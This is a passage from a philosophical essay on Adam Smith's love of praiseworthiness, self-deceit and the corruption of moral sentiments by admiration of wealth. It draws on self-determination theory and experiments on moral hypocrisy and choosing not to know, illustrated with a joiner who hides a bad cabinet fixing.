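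Under introjected regulation, the apprentice finds the timber even when nobody will check, because he would be ashamed not to or wants to feel like a proper joiner. He has taken in the rule without accepting the value behind it, and his self-esteem depends on keeping it. Under identified regulation, he finds the timber because he thinks it matters that cabinets stay on the wall. Under integrated regulation, he has also reconciled this value with the other things he cares about, such as finishing on time.

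Intrinsic motivation, unlike all of these, means doing something for the enjoyment of doing it. An apprentice can believe in sound fixings and still find the work tedious. Deci and Ryan classify even integrated regulation as extrinsic, because the work serves a purpose beyond itself. But they group it with identified and intrinsic motivation as "autonomous", because the person acts willingly, and they call external and introjected regulation "controlled". *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective* (Ryan and Deci, 2020) reports that well-internalized extrinsic motives predict good results in education, as intrinsic ones do.

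A motive can be autonomous even if other people influenced it. The apprentice may have learned everything he believes about fixings from his master, but his motive is autonomous if he now agrees with what he was taught.

### Asking children why they do their homework

Ryan and Connell (1989) measured these motives in *Perceived Locus of Causality and Internalization*. They began by asking 355 American pupils in the third to sixth grades why they did their homework, worked in class, tried to answer questions and tried to do well at school. The pupils rated each listed reason from 1 (not at all true) to 4 (very true).

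If the motives differ in how far a child has internalized them, neighbouring motives should occur together more often than distant ones. The table gives the correlations between four reasons for doing homework. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and one near zero means that two answers are barely related.

| | The teacher will yell (external) | I'd be ashamed (introjected) | I want to learn (identified) |
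|---|---|---|---|
| I'd be ashamed (introjected) | .30 | | |
| I want to learn (identified) | .12 | .34 | |
| It's fun (intrinsic) | −.16 | .09 | .41 |

Children who feared the teacher's yelling were somewhat more likely to mention shame and slightly less likely to find homework fun. Ryan and Connell found much the same order in three further samples, with 718 children altogether. They also asked children and teenagers why they would keep a promise or refrain from hitting someone. The answers they offered included no intrinsic reasons, because it makes little sense to say that not hitting people is fun.

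Researchers often combine the scores into a relative autonomy index, which is a weighted sum. The usual weights are:

Index = −2 × external − 1 × introjected + 1 × identified + 2 × intrinsic

Suppose two joiners, Innes and Kerr, always redo a bad fixing, even behind a panel, and each fills in a questionnaire about why.

| Reason for redoing the fixing | Weight | Innes | Kerr |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'd get into trouble otherwise (external) | −2 | 2 | 1 |
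| I'd feel worthless otherwise (introjected) | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| It matters that the cabinet is safe (identified) | +1 | 2 | 4 |
| I enjoy getting it right (intrinsic) | +2 | 2 | 3 |

Innes scores −4 − 4 + 2 + 4 = −2, and Kerr scores −2 − 2 + 4 + 6 = 6. These scores are far apart on a scale from −9 to 9, though a customer who watched them work for a year might never see a difference.

### What produces each motive

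Deci and Ryan's theory links introjection to conditional regard, in which parents give a child more affection when it behaves as they want and less when it doesn't. The child learns that its parents' esteem depends on what it does, and comes to esteem itself on the same terms. Parents encourage identification, by contrast, when they explain the reason for a rule, acknowledge that the child may not feel like following it, and leave some choice. Assor and colleagues think parents can still set limits and show disappointment in what a child did, as long as they don't suggest that they love the child less.

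Experimental evidence backs the part about reasons and choice. Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994), in *Facilitating Internalization*, gave students a dull task, watching a computer screen and pressing a key when a light appeared. They varied whether the experimenter gave a reason for the task, acknowledged that it might be boring, and used language that conveyed choice. Afterwards they left the students free to carry on or stop. Students given more of this support carried on for longer. Those who carried on longest tended to value and enjoy the task more if they had been well supported, but less if they had been poorly supported, as one would expect if the latter only felt they ought to continue.

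Pressing a key for a few minutes is very different from forming a conscience, and the evidence about parents is weaker because researchers cannot assign children to parents at random. Assor and colleagues asked 110 university students how much each parent's affection had depended on the student controlling their emotions, helping others, doing well at school and succeeding in sport. They also asked the students about feelings of inner compulsion and of choice, and about their behaviour over the past year.

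Conditional regard from either parent correlated with compulsion in all four areas, although the correlation for mothers and schoolwork was only .15 and fell just short of statistical significance. For helping, mothers' conditional regard had a correlation of .53 with compulsion, but only .16 with how often students reported helping and zero with feeling that they chose to help.

Among students who felt equally compelled to help, those whose fathers had made affection conditional on helping did so less often. The researchers suggest that conditional regard adds pressure to help but undermines better reasons for helping. They recognise that such a reversal can be a statistical artefact, but think this one fits their theory too well to dismiss. Conditional regard was also associated with shorter-lived satisfaction after success and fluctuating self-esteem.

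Their other study involved 124 mothers and their daughters at university. Mothers who remembered their own fathers' affection depending on schoolwork had lower self-esteem (a correlation of −.31), and their daughters were more likely to say that their mothers' affection also depended on schoolwork (.36). The second correlation is harder to dismiss than most because it compares two people's answers, but it could still reflect a temperament that runs in the family or a family habit of talking a lot about marks.

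Parents may not avoid the damage by rewarding good behaviour with extra affection and never withdrawing it. *The Emotional and Academic Consequences of Parental Conditional Regard* (Roth, Assor and colleagues, 2009) examined the two practices separately in groups of 169 and 156 Israeli ninth-graders. Withdrawing affection was associated with resentment, and through resentment with poor control of negative emotions. Adding affection was associated with inner compulsion, and through that compulsion with suppressing emotions and studying for grades. Support for the child's autonomy was associated with a sense of choice and an interest in the work. If these associations are causal, extra affection for good behaviour can make a child behave well without giving the child any reason to think the behaviour is good.

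### Persistence, anxiety and well-being

Innes and Kerr might still differ in how long they keep up their standards and how much distress this causes them. Among the schoolchildren Ryan and Connell studied, introjected, identified and intrinsic reasons were all associated with trying hard, but introjected reasons had the strongest link with a tendency to worry and criticize oneself after failing.

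The largest test with students is *Student Motivation and Associated Outcomes* (2021), a meta-analysis of 344 samples with 223,209 participants that covers 26 outcomes. Identified motives were especially strongly linked to persistence, and intrinsic motives to success and well-being. Introjected motives were linked to both persistence and signs of ill-being. External motives had no clear link to persistence and were linked to lower well-being. Howard, Slemp and Wang (2024) cite these results to support the claim that people who feel competent, connected to others and free to act willingly internalize values more deeply, and do better as a result. The 2021 results concern only the last part of that claim, the link between internalization and doing better.

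So introjection keeps people working. Innes may go on making sound fixings for years, and someone who cared only about the cabinets would have little reason to prefer Kerr. Research on exercise suggests that Innes is more likely than Kerr to give up, although most of it concerns controlled motives in general, not introjection alone. *From motivation to movement*, a recent study of students' physical activity, cites a systematic review that linked identified and intrinsic motives to lasting exercise, and controlled motives more to short-term participation. But a survey of 575 Portuguese exercisers, summarised in *Application of the hierarchical model of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation* (2025), found a weaker pattern. People who felt more thwarted and controlled tended to persist less, but these feelings had no significant effect on persistence in the researchers' statistical model.

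Effects in this field are seldom large. Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues (2022), in *We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True*, reviewed 60 meta-analyses of the theory and argued for more generous standards for judging effect sizes than psychologists once used. They cite an average correlation in psychology of .21, and recent guidelines that count .20 as medium and .30 as large. A correlation of .20 means one measure accounts for 4 per cent of the variation in the other. That can matter across a school system, but it does little to predict what one apprentice will do. Ryan co-founded the theory, so reviews by people with less invested in it would also be useful.

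### Objections to the scale

The motives may not lie on one continuum. Ryan and Connell ran a factor analysis, which finds answers that cluster together, on their largest sample. It produced two clusters, one near the external end and one near the internal end, and the introjected reasons mostly overlapped both. They kept the four categories because two clusters would have left out the middle motives, which they most wanted to study.

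That is reasonable, but the ordered correlations show only that neighbouring motives resemble each other, not that each person has one position on a line. In the same sample, external and identified reasons had a positive correlation of .30, so the children who worried most about trouble also tended to care more about learning. The index doesn't show this overlap. A joiner who answers 4 to every question scores zero, and so does one who answers 1 to every question, although the first has every possible reason to redo the fixing and the second has almost none. Defenders can reply that the theory puts motives in order and allows a person to have several at once. That is a good defence, but it is also a reason not to summarise a person's motives in a single number.

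More seriously, most of the evidence comes from people's reports about themselves, often collected on one occasion. An unhappy student may remember his parents as colder than they were and also feel more driven, without either having caused the other. Assor and colleagues acknowledge this and ask for studies that follow people over time. Some of their questions make the problem worse. One question about introjected helping is whether something inside compels the student to be "overly sensitive" to other people's needs. A student who agrees has already said that his helpfulness is excessive, so it would be surprising if he were content with it.

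Ryan and Connell note that they set out to study how people understand their own reasons, which may not be what moves them. They add that people are especially likely to misreport introjected motives. A joiner driven by guilt would probably rather believe that he cares about safe cabinets, and he may sincerely tick that reason on the questionnaire.

Introjection also covers both seeking pride and avoiding shame, and these may work differently. Some later questionnaires score them separately, and avoiding shame generally turns out to be more harmful. A joiner who looks forward to being proud of a kitchen may enjoy his work, while one who dreads being ashamed of it may put off starting. Deci and Ryan's supporters can answer that pride is precarious too if a joiner's whole opinion of himself depends on his next kitchen. That is a reason to expect some similarity between the two motives, but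 it doesn't justify adding their scores together.

### Where Smith's desire belongs

The love of praiseworthiness can look like a clear case of introjection. Smith's inner judge originates outside the person, and someone who wants its approval wants to feel proud of himself and fears feeling ashamed. The murderer who confesses because he can't bear his own horror is clearly acting under compulsion. Mandeville's secret benefactor, whose reward is contemplating his own worth, closely fits the pride-seeking half of introjection.

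If the desire to be worthy of praise that Smith describes is introjected, it may have more to do with the self than he hoped. In *Perceived Parental Conditional Regard*, college students who thought their parents' affection had been conditional were more prone to introjection and to helping others for self-oriented reasons. Students whose parents had supported their autonomy had internalized values more fully and were more inclined to help for the other person's sake. Whether wanting to be worthy is itself self-regarding is a separate question.

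But Smith also says that we want to be praiseworthy because we admire certain conduct in other people and want to be like them. An apprentice doesn't have to be pressured into admiring a well-made joint. His motive is identified, because he already values good joints before he asks whether his own are as good. Smith's man whose merit goes unseen also seems to have a lasting satisfaction, whereas the satisfaction that goes with introjection soon fades.

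Remorse can't be used to choose between these readings, because people can feel guilty about failing a standard they fully endorse. In Assor and colleagues' student survey, people who felt compelled to be helpful expected more guilt and shame when they failed to help, but so did people who felt they chose to be helpful. The researchers took this as a sign that their measure might work less well for helping. Smith would have expected the finding, since someone who values kindness ought to feel bad about being unkind.

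Questionnaires are not much help here either. Ryan and Connell's introjected reasons include both wanting to be liked and fearing being ashamed of oneself, so they mix the love of praise with something closer to the love of praiseworthiness. When they asked about moral conduct in two rural schools, introjected and identified reasons correlated at .87 and .88 after correction for measurement error, which makes them almost indistinguishable. The two differed in a suburban high school, where identified reasons correlated modestly with principled moral reasoning (.20) and introjected reasons did not.

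A change in the standard might separate them better. Suppose tests show a cheap bracket to be as safe as the timber fixing Innes and Kerr learned to make, and both men believe the tests. Kerr will switch, because he only wanted the cabinet to be safe. Innes may feel guilty every time he uses the bracket. Smith's man should switch too, because he asks what a well-informed spectator would approve of, and that spectator would know about the tests. In that respect his desire is closer to identification.

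Self-determination theory's grades of motivation combine two things, whether a person endorses a standard and whether his self-esteem depends on meeting it. The man Smith describes, who wants to deserve praise, may endorse his standard completely and still think himself worthless whenever he falls short, so he is not a pure case of either identification or introjection. A healthy love of praiseworthiness would need the endorsement with less of the dependence.

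Endorsing a standard also doesn't make it a good one. Reid, who drew the staircase, may have thought carefully about his town's view that designers deserve all the credit and sincerely agreed with it. He would then score well on identified motivation, even though the newspaper would still leave out Moffat's name.

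## Self-deceit and the partial inner judge

Reid misjudged the staircase because his town had taught him a bad standard, but people can misjudge themselves even when their standard is sound. The joiner who hid the bad fixing knows that a cabinet should hang from solid timber and would say so at once about another man's work. In Part III, chapter 4 of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith explains how such a man can persuade himself that he has done nothing wrong.

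### Before acting and afterwards

Smith thinks passion misleads people when they are about to act. It is late on Friday, the joiner wants to go home, and finding the timber would take another three hours. If he tries to imagine what an impartial person would think of the quick fixing, Smith expects him to catch only glimpses of that view, distorted by his hurry. The joiner decides that any reasonable person would expect the cabinet to hold.

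By Monday the joiner is no longer in a hurry and could judge the fixing almost as coolly as a stranger. But his judgment now comes too late to affect what he did on Friday, and he has a different reason to misjudge it. His opinion of himself depends on what he thinks of his past conduct, and thinking badly of himself hurts, so he avoids thinking about the fixing. Smith says that facing one's own faults takes the nerve of a surgeon who can operate on himself without trembling. Some people even try to revive the feelings that misled them. The joiner might go over how hard the customer bargained until he is angry enough to feel that she got what she paid for.

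Bréban and Jaffro (2025), in *Rules Within or Without?*, distinguish attributing one's own view to the impartial spectator from refusing to look at what the spectator sees. A man who refuses to look still has an honest judge he could consult, but a man who attributes his own view to the spectator has corrupted that judge and will be reassured whenever he consults it. He may never regret anything, so a settled conscience is poor evidence that he behaved well.

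Smith also uses self-deceit to argue against Hutcheson's moral sense. He argues that if people had a special faculty for perceiving the beauty or ugliness of passions, they would judge their own passions best, since those are closest to it, but in fact they judge their own worst. Hutcheson could reply that a sense can also fail at close range, as when someone holds a page too close to his eyes to read it.

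### The cheaper way to feel worthy

A man who wants only praise has little need to deceive himself about the fixing, since he can enjoy the customer's compliment even if he knows the work is bad. That knowledge would spoil the compliment for the joiner who wants to deserve it. His shame depends on what he believes he did, so he can end it by spending three hours redoing the work or, more easily, by thinking selectively until he believes it was sound.

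He would still refuse a drug that made him remember a sound fixing, because he would have to admit why he was taking it. He never faces that choice when he deceives himself. He avoids one thought and dwells on another, and neither seems dishonest at the time.

The love of praiseworthiness therefore gives people a motive for self-deceit that a simple love of praise does not, and an engineer who builds an inner judge into a machine should expect something similar. The temptation should be greatest for someone whose self-esteem depends on meeting the standard. Innes, who would feel worthless if he left a bad fixing, has more to lose by admitting to one than Kerr, who mainly wants the cabinet to be safe. But the same desire gives people a reason to resist self-deceit, because they want to be worthy, not just to believe they are. Smith was not optimistic about the result, and called self-deceit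 the source of "half the disorders of human life".

### General rules

Smith's remedy starts from the fact that people judge others better than they judge themselves. When they see someone betray a friend, they are disgusted, and they hear everyone around them express the same disgust. After enough cases like this, they form a general rule against such acts and resolve never to commit them. Smith insists that the reactions come before the rule, so the first person to witness a murder did not need a principle about murder to be horrified.

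Smith's example of a rule at work is a man furious with an enemy. If this were the first time he had thought about revenge, he would think it perfectly just to kill his enemy and would be sure that every impartial spectator agreed. But he has seen how revenge looks when other people take it, and he has long since made it a rule not to take it himself. He hesitates and trembles, and the rule may hold him back, though Smith admits it may not.

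Bréban and Jaffro explain why a rule can work when imagining a spectator fails. The rule summarises what spectators have felt in the past, but a person can follow it without consulting one. An angry man can more easily imagine a spectator who agrees with him than forget a rule he has repeated for twenty years.

Rules protect people best against self-deceit where they are exact. Smith compares the rules of justice to grammar, and the rules of the other virtues to a critic's advice on writing elegantly. If I owe a man ten pounds, the rules of justice specify how much I must pay him and when, but the rules of gratitude don't specify how much I should lend a man who once lent me money and now needs some himself, or for how long. Similarly, the joiner has less room to argue with a rule that every cabinet must hang from solid timber than with a rule to do decent work for the price. Smith thinks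 that even exact rules fail once a person starts looking for exceptions that seem harmless, like the thief who tells himself that a rich man will never miss the money.

Bréban and Jaffro take a more awkward objection from one of Butler's sermons. People readily approve of a rule in general without noticing that it applies to them. In the Bible, King David takes another man's wife and arranges the man's death. When the prophet Nathan tells him about a rich man who stole a poor man's only lamb, David angrily condemns the rich man without recognising himself.

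On their reading, Smith answers that knowing a rule isn't enough. It has to become a habit, and people have to feel reverence for it at the moment of choosing. That is easier if they believe the rule has an authority outside themselves, and many believe it comes from God. This is a good answer to Hobbes, who argued that a promise to oneself binds nobody, because whoever makes it can cancel it. Smith's rules come from shared experience, so one person can't cancel them. But it only partly answers Butler, because reverence makes a man afraid to break a rule when he knows he is breaking it, and David didn't realize the story was about him.

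A rule can also be wrong. Smith pities people who sincerely follow a mistaken conscience, and says that false religion is almost the only thing that can badly distort conscience. This is hard to reconcile with what he writes elsewhere about political parties.

### Friends, factions and strangers

If people form their rules from the reactions of those around them, it matters who is around them. Smith thinks moral feelings are most easily corrupted when an indulgent and partial spectator is close by and an impartial one is far away. If the joiner drinks with men who also hide bad fixings, they will tell him that everybody does it, and he will feel better.

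Smith's main example is war. When two countries quarrel, the only impartial spectators are neutral nations, and they are too far away for anyone to care what they think. Each citizen wants the approval of his fellow citizens, who are as angry as he is, and the best way to please them is to enrage the enemy. His fellow citizens admire an ambassador who cheats a foreign minister and think a man who refuses to cheat is a fool.

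Factions within a country are often worse. Smith says that the few people who keep their judgment in such a quarrel have no influence, because both sides despise them, and that a true party man hates candour above all. Partisans even attribute their own prejudices to God, so a fanatic who appeals to God, the last of Smith's courts, will only confirm his own opinion.

Smith advises seeking out people who have no reason to be indulgent, because the "man within" often needs a real spectator to wake him up. Someone in trouble should go out among strangers, and even enemies, instead of grieving with close friends. Someone who is doing well should spend time with people who don't depend on him and can value him only for his character. Smith warns elsewhere that admiration for wealth and rank corrupts spectators too.

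Impartial people, however, often don't know the relevant facts. The joiner's customer would not excuse the fixing, but she doesn't know about it, and the drinking companions who do know will excuse it.

### Tossing a coin behind a closed door

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested how people behave when they can seem fair without being fair. *In a Very Different Voice* (1997) reported their first experiments. Each participant assigned one task to himself and another to somebody he would never meet, who would not know that anyone had made the choice. One task gave a chance of winning a prize, and the other was dull and paid nothing extra. In the first study, 16 of the 20 participants took the better task, but only one of the 20 said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do.

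In the second study the experimenters supplied a coin and suggested that participants might toss it. Ten of the 20 tossed it, and nine of those ten got the better task. Ten tosses of a fair coin would produce nine or more such results only about 1 per cent of the time. Sie (2015), in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*, reports that those who tossed the coin and took the better task rated the morality of their decision at 7.11 out of 9 on average, compared with 3.56 for those who took it without tossing. When participants expected the other person to learn how they had decided, 80 per cent used the coin, but they got the better task just as often.

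Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, labelled the sides of the coin to rule out confusion about which side meant what, and the results were no fairer. In a 2002 follow-up, *Moral hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and Chen found no support for the idea that honest winners accounted for the high moral ratings. In one of their studies, as Sie describes it, they secretly watched the toss through a small gap in a covered window. People who overrode the toss still rated the morality of their decision at 5.56, compared with 3.89 for people who had taken the better task without tossing.

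Batson and colleagues then placed a mirror in the room, because earlier research had found that people who can see themselves cheat less. With the mirror there, those who tossed the coin divided the tasks fairly. Among those who did not toss it, the share taking the better task fell to 62 per cent.

But the mirror worked only if the experimenters had first mentioned the standard of giving each person an equal chance. Without that reminder, participants facing a mirror adjusted their standards to fit their behaviour. When asked what the most moral choice was, four people in this small group said it was to give oneself the better task, five said there was no morally right way to decide, and only three favoured a random method.

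This is the most useful result for Smith's theory, if it holds up in larger groups. Making people look at themselves made them fairer only when they already had a definite rule in mind, which is what Smith's general rules are supposed to provide. Batson (2008), in *Moral masquerades*, adds that asking people to imagine themselves in the other person's place had only limited effects. That may fit Smith's view that a fair comparison requires a third person's perspective.

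### Whom were they fooling?

Batson concludes that people want to appear moral, to themselves as well as others, while avoiding the cost of being moral. Sie doubts that most of the participants did anything wrong. Suppose two people kneel to help a stranger pick up her shopping and notice an expensive bracelet at the same moment. They seem to have an equal claim to it, so it would be natural to toss a coin. But if one of them had got there first and seen it alone, few people would think he had to offer the latecomer a toss. The position of a participant who can assign the tasks is ambiguous, and the experimenters suggested that the other person had an equal claim by mentioning fairness. So participants may have called a rule "moral" even though they don't live by it and don't need to.

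That is a fair defence of those who took the better task openly, but it doesn't excuse anyone who tossed the coin, lost, and took the better task anyway. Few people did this. In the 1997 study, about five of the ten who tossed should have lost, but only one took the worse task, so roughly four of the 20 participants cheated.

It is also uncertain whether the cheats deceived themselves. *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* reports three later studies in which 256 participants divided money between themselves and someone else. They were willing to let a coin decide only if they could fudge the result, so they seem to have known what they were doing. The hypocrites also tended to value conformity, which suggests that they cared how they looked to others. The working-paper version, *Moral hypocrisy: Self-deception or impression management?*, includes another study, in which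 hypocrisy fell when people became more aware of how common it is.

So a cheat who rates his decision at 5.56 may believe that rating, or he may only want the experimenter to think he does. The joiner who knows the fixing is bad and hides it is like the second kind of cheat. He has a working inner judge and ignores it, whereas the man Smith describes has persuaded his inner judge to approve.

### Choosing not to know

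It is easier to keep a good opinion of oneself by never learning the facts than by misjudging them. A joiner who suspects there is no timber behind the plaster can decide not to tap the wall.

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang studied this in a 2007 experiment. One person chose between taking $6 while another participant got $1, and an even split of $5 each. In the basic version, the chooser could see both people's payments, and about three-quarters chose the even split. In another version, a chance draw had decided whether the other person's payments stayed the same or were swapped, so taking $6 might harm or help that person. The chooser could find out for free by clicking a button, but over 40 per cent did not. When the payments were in fact unchanged, only a little over a third chose $5 each.

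Many researchers have since run versions of the experiment. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 results from them, covering 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. About 40 per cent of participants avoided the information. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could stay ignorant than when the experimenters told them the consequences. In a summary for general readers, Vu writes that they fell from 55 per cent to 39.

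People might not click because they don't care about the other person, or because they aren't paying attention. Vu and colleagues therefore compared people who chose to find out with people the experimenters told without asking. Those who chose to find out were about 7 points more generous, which suggests that less generous people tend to avoid the information.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of what the avoiders would have done if they had known. Out of 100 people, about 60 look, and 62 per cent of them, or 37 people, choose generously. When everyone has the information, 55 do. If the 60 who look would behave the same way in either case, then about 18 of the 40 avoiders would have been generous if informed, but only about two of them are generous in ignorance. The estimate pools experiments with different payments, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Still, it suggests that many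 of the avoiders are not indifferent to other people and would have acted on the facts they chose not to learn.

It is less clear whether they did so to protect their opinion of themselves. Big Think reports that the meta-analysis could not rule out inattention, since someone who clicks quickly through a dull experiment might also behave well once told. Vu suspects that self-image matters enough for moral pressure to backfire, because people have a reason not to look when their self-image is threatened, and suggests testing this systematically. If that is right, preaching to the joiner about workmanship could make him less likely to tap the wall.

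### Is self-deception for fooling other people?

Smith thought people deceive themselves because the truth about themselves is painful. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed a different explanation in 1976, in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. Animals that deceive each other also evolve to detect deception, and a liar who knows he is lying may give himself away. Natural selection should therefore favour some self-deception. Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel developed the idea at length in 2011.

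Other writers think self-deception needs no special strategy. The philosopher Alfred Mele argues that someone who wants a thing to be true notices the evidence for it more readily and tests it less severely, and that this is enough to explain most self-deception. On his account, the self-deceiver doesn't have to believe the truth in one part of his mind while hiding it from another. The psychologist Ziva Kunda added in 1990 that people reach the conclusions they want only when they can find a plausible case for them. The joiner can convince himself that the cabinet will hold, because it probably will for a couple of years, but he could not convince himself that he had used solid timber.

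The accounts differ on how an audience affects self-deception. If self-deception exists to persuade others, people should deceive themselves more when they have someone to persuade. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this in 2019 by asking participants to estimate how well they had done on an intelligence test. Before the estimate, they told some participants that they could later earn money by convincing others that they had done well. These participants became more overconfident than the others, and confidence made people more persuasive.

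That supports Trivers on what self-deception can achieve, but not necessarily on why it exists. People could learn within a lifetime that confidence persuades, and ordinary motivated reasoning would then lead them to deceive themselves. The two accounts are also partly compatible, because Mele and Kunda describe how people come to believe what suits them, while Trivers explains why they might have evolved to do so. Smith's explanation still seems necessary for self-deception about things people will never discuss with anyone.

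Smith hoped that real spectators would wake the inner judge, but the experiment suggests that a spectator who can only listen may give a person one more reason to believe his own story.

### What Nathan did

Nathan did better with David than a mere listener could have, because he knew what David had done and got him to judge the case before David knew it was his own. By the time Nathan said "Thou art the man", David had already condemned the rich man in the story by a standard he had held all along. David could hardly claim that the standard was unreasonable or that an enemy had invented it.

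Suppose the customer's sister, also a joiner, visits and takes down the panel. Over lunch she asks the man what he would think of someone who hung a cabinet on a fixing like that, and he says he wouldn't let such a person hang a picture. She has looked behind the panel, so he no longer controls what evidence his judge has. She also doesn't work for him or drink with him. If he could choose his inspector, he would be tempted to choose an indulgent one, much as partisans choose their company. Because she asked about someone else's fixing, he stated his rule before he had a reason to bend it.

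She could still be wrong. The court that condemned Calas also claimed to know what he had done. So the joiner should change his mind because of the fixing she found, which he can check himself, and not because she is angry or other people agree with her.

He also has to care about the answer. David confessed when he could have had Nathan thrown out. A man who wanted only praise would have put the panel back and asked the sister not to mention it.

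## Admiration of the rich and great

The customer's sister could correct the joiner because she would have condemned that fixing in anybody's kitchen. Smith also worried about a mistake she might well have shared, the habit of admiring the rich and powerful and despising or neglecting the poor. In 1790 he added a chapter on this habit, *Of the Corruption of Our Moral Sentiments*, to Part I of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. He calls the habit "the great and most universal cause" of that corruption.

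The new chapter replaced one on the Stoics, in which Smith had argued that people's preference for high rank is largely unfounded because a person can behave well, and so deserve approval, in any condition of life. In 1790 he asked how this preference affects people's moral judgment.

### Why splendour attracts sympathy

Spectators share someone's joy more willingly than his grief, because sharing joy is pleasant and sharing grief hurts. Liberty Fund's *Portrait of Adam Smith* connects this with people's tendency to approve too readily of anyone whose success is obvious, and to hide in shame when they are poor or unlucky themselves.

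Smith thinks imagination adds to the effect. People picture the life of the great as almost perfectly happy and hate to see anything spoil it, so an injury to a king arouses "ten times more compassion and resentment" than the same injury to anyone else. Smith says all the innocent blood shed in the civil wars provoked less indignation than the death of Charles I.

Most of these admirers expect nothing in return, since the great can do favours for only a few people. Smith's example is Louis XIV, whom all Europe regarded for most of his reign as the perfect model of a great prince. Smith attributes this reputation to Louis's position as the most powerful king in Europe, his graceful figure and his noble voice, rather than to justice, hard work, knowledge or courage. Louis's historian, Voltaire, added that his way of walking would have been ridiculous in anyone of lower rank.

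### Two roads to esteem

"We desire both to be respectable and to be respected," Smith writes, restating in terms of respect the desire to deserve praise and the desire to receive it. He describes two roads to respect, one through wisdom and virtue and the other through wealth and greatness. Smith says that everybody notices the rich and great, while only a few careful observers notice the wise and virtuous.

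Smith thinks the respect people feel for virtue differs from the respect they feel for wealth, and that the difference is not hard to see. But the two feelings are similar enough that inattentive people confuse them. Given two men of equal merit, nearly everyone respects the richer one more. People also resent a single lapse in a poor man more than a fashionable man's constant and open contempt for the same rules.

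Smith says that for most people the road to virtue and the road to fortune are nearly the same. Someone in a middling or lower trade needs real skill to succeed, isn't powerful enough to ignore the law, and depends on the good opinion of neighbours and equals, who seldom give it to people who behave badly, so honesty is almost always the best policy. Smith is a little too optimistic here, because this holds only where the neighbours can judge the work. The joiner who hid his bad fixing is in a middling trade, and he profits well from his dishonesty until the cabinet falls, because nobody can see the fault before then.

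Virtue and success no longer go together at royal courts and in the drawing-rooms of the great. Success there depends on the favour of ignorant, proud superiors who mostly want to be amused, so being able to please counts for more than being able to serve. When Louis XIII asked the old Duke of Sully for advice in an emergency, the courtiers whispered and smiled at Sully's unfashionable clothes. Sully told the king that the king's father used to send the buffoons out of the room before consulting him.

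Some of the people Smith describes on the second road judge their own conduct correctly, but their love of praise overrides that judgment. Vain men boast of fashionable vices that they privately disapprove of and may not have, and are ashamed of virtues that they practise in secret. The ambitious man commits crimes to reach a high position, expecting to behave so splendidly there that everyone will forget them. Smith says that the man himself never forgets them, and feels remorse even while people applaud him. "Never" is too strong, because nobody can know how many such men feel no remorse, just as nobody can know this about undetected criminals.

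Unlike the ambitious man, the crowd that applauds him has no stake in the matter, but its judgment has still gone wrong. Smith calls most people "disinterested admirers" of wealth and greatness, meaning that they admire it sincerely and get nothing for doing so.

### Good for order and bad for judgment

Smith calls this admiration the great cause of corruption, but in the same sentence he says it is necessary for establishing and maintaining ranks and social order. Elsewhere in the 1790 edition, he suggests that peace rests more securely on birth and fortune, which everyone can see, than on wisdom and virtue, which are hard to detect. People would presumably keep disagreeing about a ranking based on virtue.

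The two claims are consistent, because a habit can keep the peace and still spoil people's judgment. But Smith also says that people can hardly bring themselves to oppose a king even when the order of society seems to require it, and that they soon relent if they do. When a crowd seized James II as he tried to escape by ship, compassion for him almost prevented the Revolution of 1688. Smith doesn't explain how a country could keep the deference that prevents civil wars without also protecting bad kings.

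### Rasmussen, Liu and Sagar

Scholars disagree about whether the chapter is a criticism of economic inequality. Rasmussen (2016), in *Adam Smith on What Is Wrong with Economic Inequality*, argues that Smith saw both benefits and harms in inequality. Some inequality encourages people to produce more and makes politics more stable, but extreme inequality leads people to sympathize more fully and readily with the rich than with the poor, which undermines both morality and happiness. Liu (2023), in *Smith at 300*, summarizes Rasmussen's view as being that the core problem with inequality in modern commercial societies is this distortion of sympathy, not the mere existence of wealth and poverty.

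Liu herself thinks Smith is describing a universal feature of the human mind. On her reading, the main difficulty is knowing whether we respect someone for his wealth or for his wisdom and virtue. She draws on Paul Sagar, who stresses that Smith called the cause "universal" and said moralists in all ages had complained of it. *A Moral Philosophy for Commercial Society?* (Sagar, 2023) challenges the broader assumption that Smith's book is about modern commercial society. In *Paul Sagar*, a review of Sagar's earlier book on Smith, Bunn (2023) finds him persuasive on this point but adds that Smith did identify ways markets could do moral harm.

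Liu and Sagar seem to be right about commerce, since Smith's worst examples come from courts and he expects the most virtue from people who have to satisfy customers and neighbours. But Rasmussen's argument is about extreme inequality, which existed long before modern commerce, and a weakness that everyone shares can still do more damage in some places than in others. People have less splendour to admire where nobody is very rich, and more of the ambitious have to live like courtiers when a few people control every promotion.

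### When the whole audience is wrong

Suppose the richest man in Reid's town is a landlord named Geddes, who saves money by having the cabinets in forty rented kitchens hung on bad fixings. Everyone knows and calls him shrewd, but they call a jobbing joiner a cheat for doing the same thing in one kitchen. An apprentice who grows up hearing this will learn to judge the two men differently for the same act.

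The apprentice isn't deceiving himself, because he gains nothing by admiring Geddes and would judge himself the same way if he later became a landlord. He doesn't belong to a faction either, because Geddes's tenants may admire Geddes too. So he will get the same answer if he imagines changing places with Geddes or asks a neighbour who has no stake.

Elliot's objection applies here too. The townspeople's approval of Geddes counts as deserved, because they know about the fixings and most of them have nothing to gain from him. Smith comes close to admitting this when he says that wealth without merit hardly deserves respect, but that it gets respect so constantly that the rich may be "in some respects, the natural objects of it".

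Smith's remark about inattentive observers suggests a solution. A spectator may have to be attentive as well as informed and impartial, meaning that he notices what he is responding to. We can test this by changing only the wealth of the person being judged. If the apprentice condemns the jobbing joiner but excuses Geddes for the same fixing, he has been responding to wealth.

The test still requires a decision about whether wealth is relevant to the act. Smith thinks it sometimes is. A rich man's carriage and household may be proper because he can afford them, while a poor man who imitates them to be thought rich will soon be a beggar. But wealth doesn't affect whether a cabinet will fall on a tenant. Someone who believes that rich people deserve more indulgence will still see nothing wrong with his two verdicts, and consulting foreigners, as Sen recommended, may not help if people everywhere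 admire wealth.

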